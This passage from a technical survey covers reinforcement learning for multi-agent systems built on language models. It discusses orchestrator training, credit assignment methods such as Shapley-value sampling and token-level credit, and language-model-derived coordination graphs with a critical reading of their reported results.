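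Companies have built larger teams. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Moonshot trained the orchestrator of its Kimi K2.5 system with reinforcement learning and reports that it can direct up to 100 subagents, or up to 300 in its successor, K2.6. These figures are the sizes of teams in use and don't show how the difficulty of training changes with the number of agents.

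Several methods divide the reward more finely. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes M-GRPO, which first estimates each agent's contribution by comparing different team compositions and then assigns credit within that agent's own work. SHARP uses the Shapley value, which is an agent's average contribution over all the groups it could join. Calculating this exactly involves 1,024 possible groups for ten agents and about 10^30 for a hundred, so SHARP uses a sample of the groups. In *LangMARL* (2026), a central critic reads the full record of an attempt and explains in words what each agent contributed.

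Of the 84 works in the orchestration survey, 23 assign reward or credit to whole agents and only two to messages. *Turning Multi-Agent Communication into Token-Level Credit with On Policy Self Distillation* (2026) instead uses messages to assign credit to earlier work. Suppose an agent gives an answer and a teammate later corrects one date in it. The algorithm shows the model that later exchange and recomputes the probability of each token in the original answer. The wrong date becomes less probable while the probabilities of the other tokens hardly change, so training can discourage that one error without penalizing the whole answer. However, the method does not measure how much the correction itself helped the team.

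### Language models as advisers to ordinary agents

A language model can also supply some of the structure that ordinary learning agents would otherwise have to find by trial and error. Gupta, Kannan and Prasanna (2026), in *Do LLM-derived graph priors improve multi-agent coordination?*, use one to propose which agents should coordinate:

1. At the start of each episode, a hand-written program describes every agent's observation in a sentence or two.
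2. The language model reads the descriptions and gives each pair of agents a number from 0 to 1, which is higher if they should coordinate more closely.
3. A neural network uses these numbers as weights to combine information from the agents' observations.
4. QMIX trains the agents and this network, while the language model stays unchanged.

The table compares the results with ordinary QMIX and with DCG, a method that uses a fixed graph. Higher scores are better.

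| Task | QMIX | DCG | Language-model graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a heavy object | −12.8 | −8.6 | −8.3 |
| Speaker and listener | −18.6 | −21.2 | −16.9 |
| Telling each other's goals | −29.9 | −28.2 | −34.4 |
| Evading an adversary | 6.4 | 38.8 | 62.9 |

Gupta and colleagues describe their method as the runner-up in the third task, but QMIX also scored higher than it did. The second and third tasks have only two agents, so each agent has only one possible partner. In the speaker and listener task, the network gives the listener a summary of what the speaker sees, which could help regardless of the number the language model chose.

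The large lead in the adversary task may also come more from the network than from the proposed graph. Graphs from five language models led to scores between 59.6 and 62.9, even though the smallest model had only half a billion parameters. The choice of model mattered more in the pushing task, where the smallest model's graphs led to a score of −19.0, worse than QMIX without a graph. Running the same network with equal weights for every pair of agents would show how much the language model's graph adds.

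The method also has a scaling problem, because the language model must judge every pair of agents at the start of each episode. Gupta and colleagues consider the time this takes manageable for up to about ten agents, which form 45 pairs, but a hundred agents form 4,950. They suggest grouping the agents first, much as SCoUT does.

*LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses the language model to control the content of messages. The model reads a description of the task and writes a protocol that turns an agent's observations into messages, then uses feedback to write two more. All three protocols stay fixed while the agents train, so the agents must learn to use the messages but don't have to invent them.
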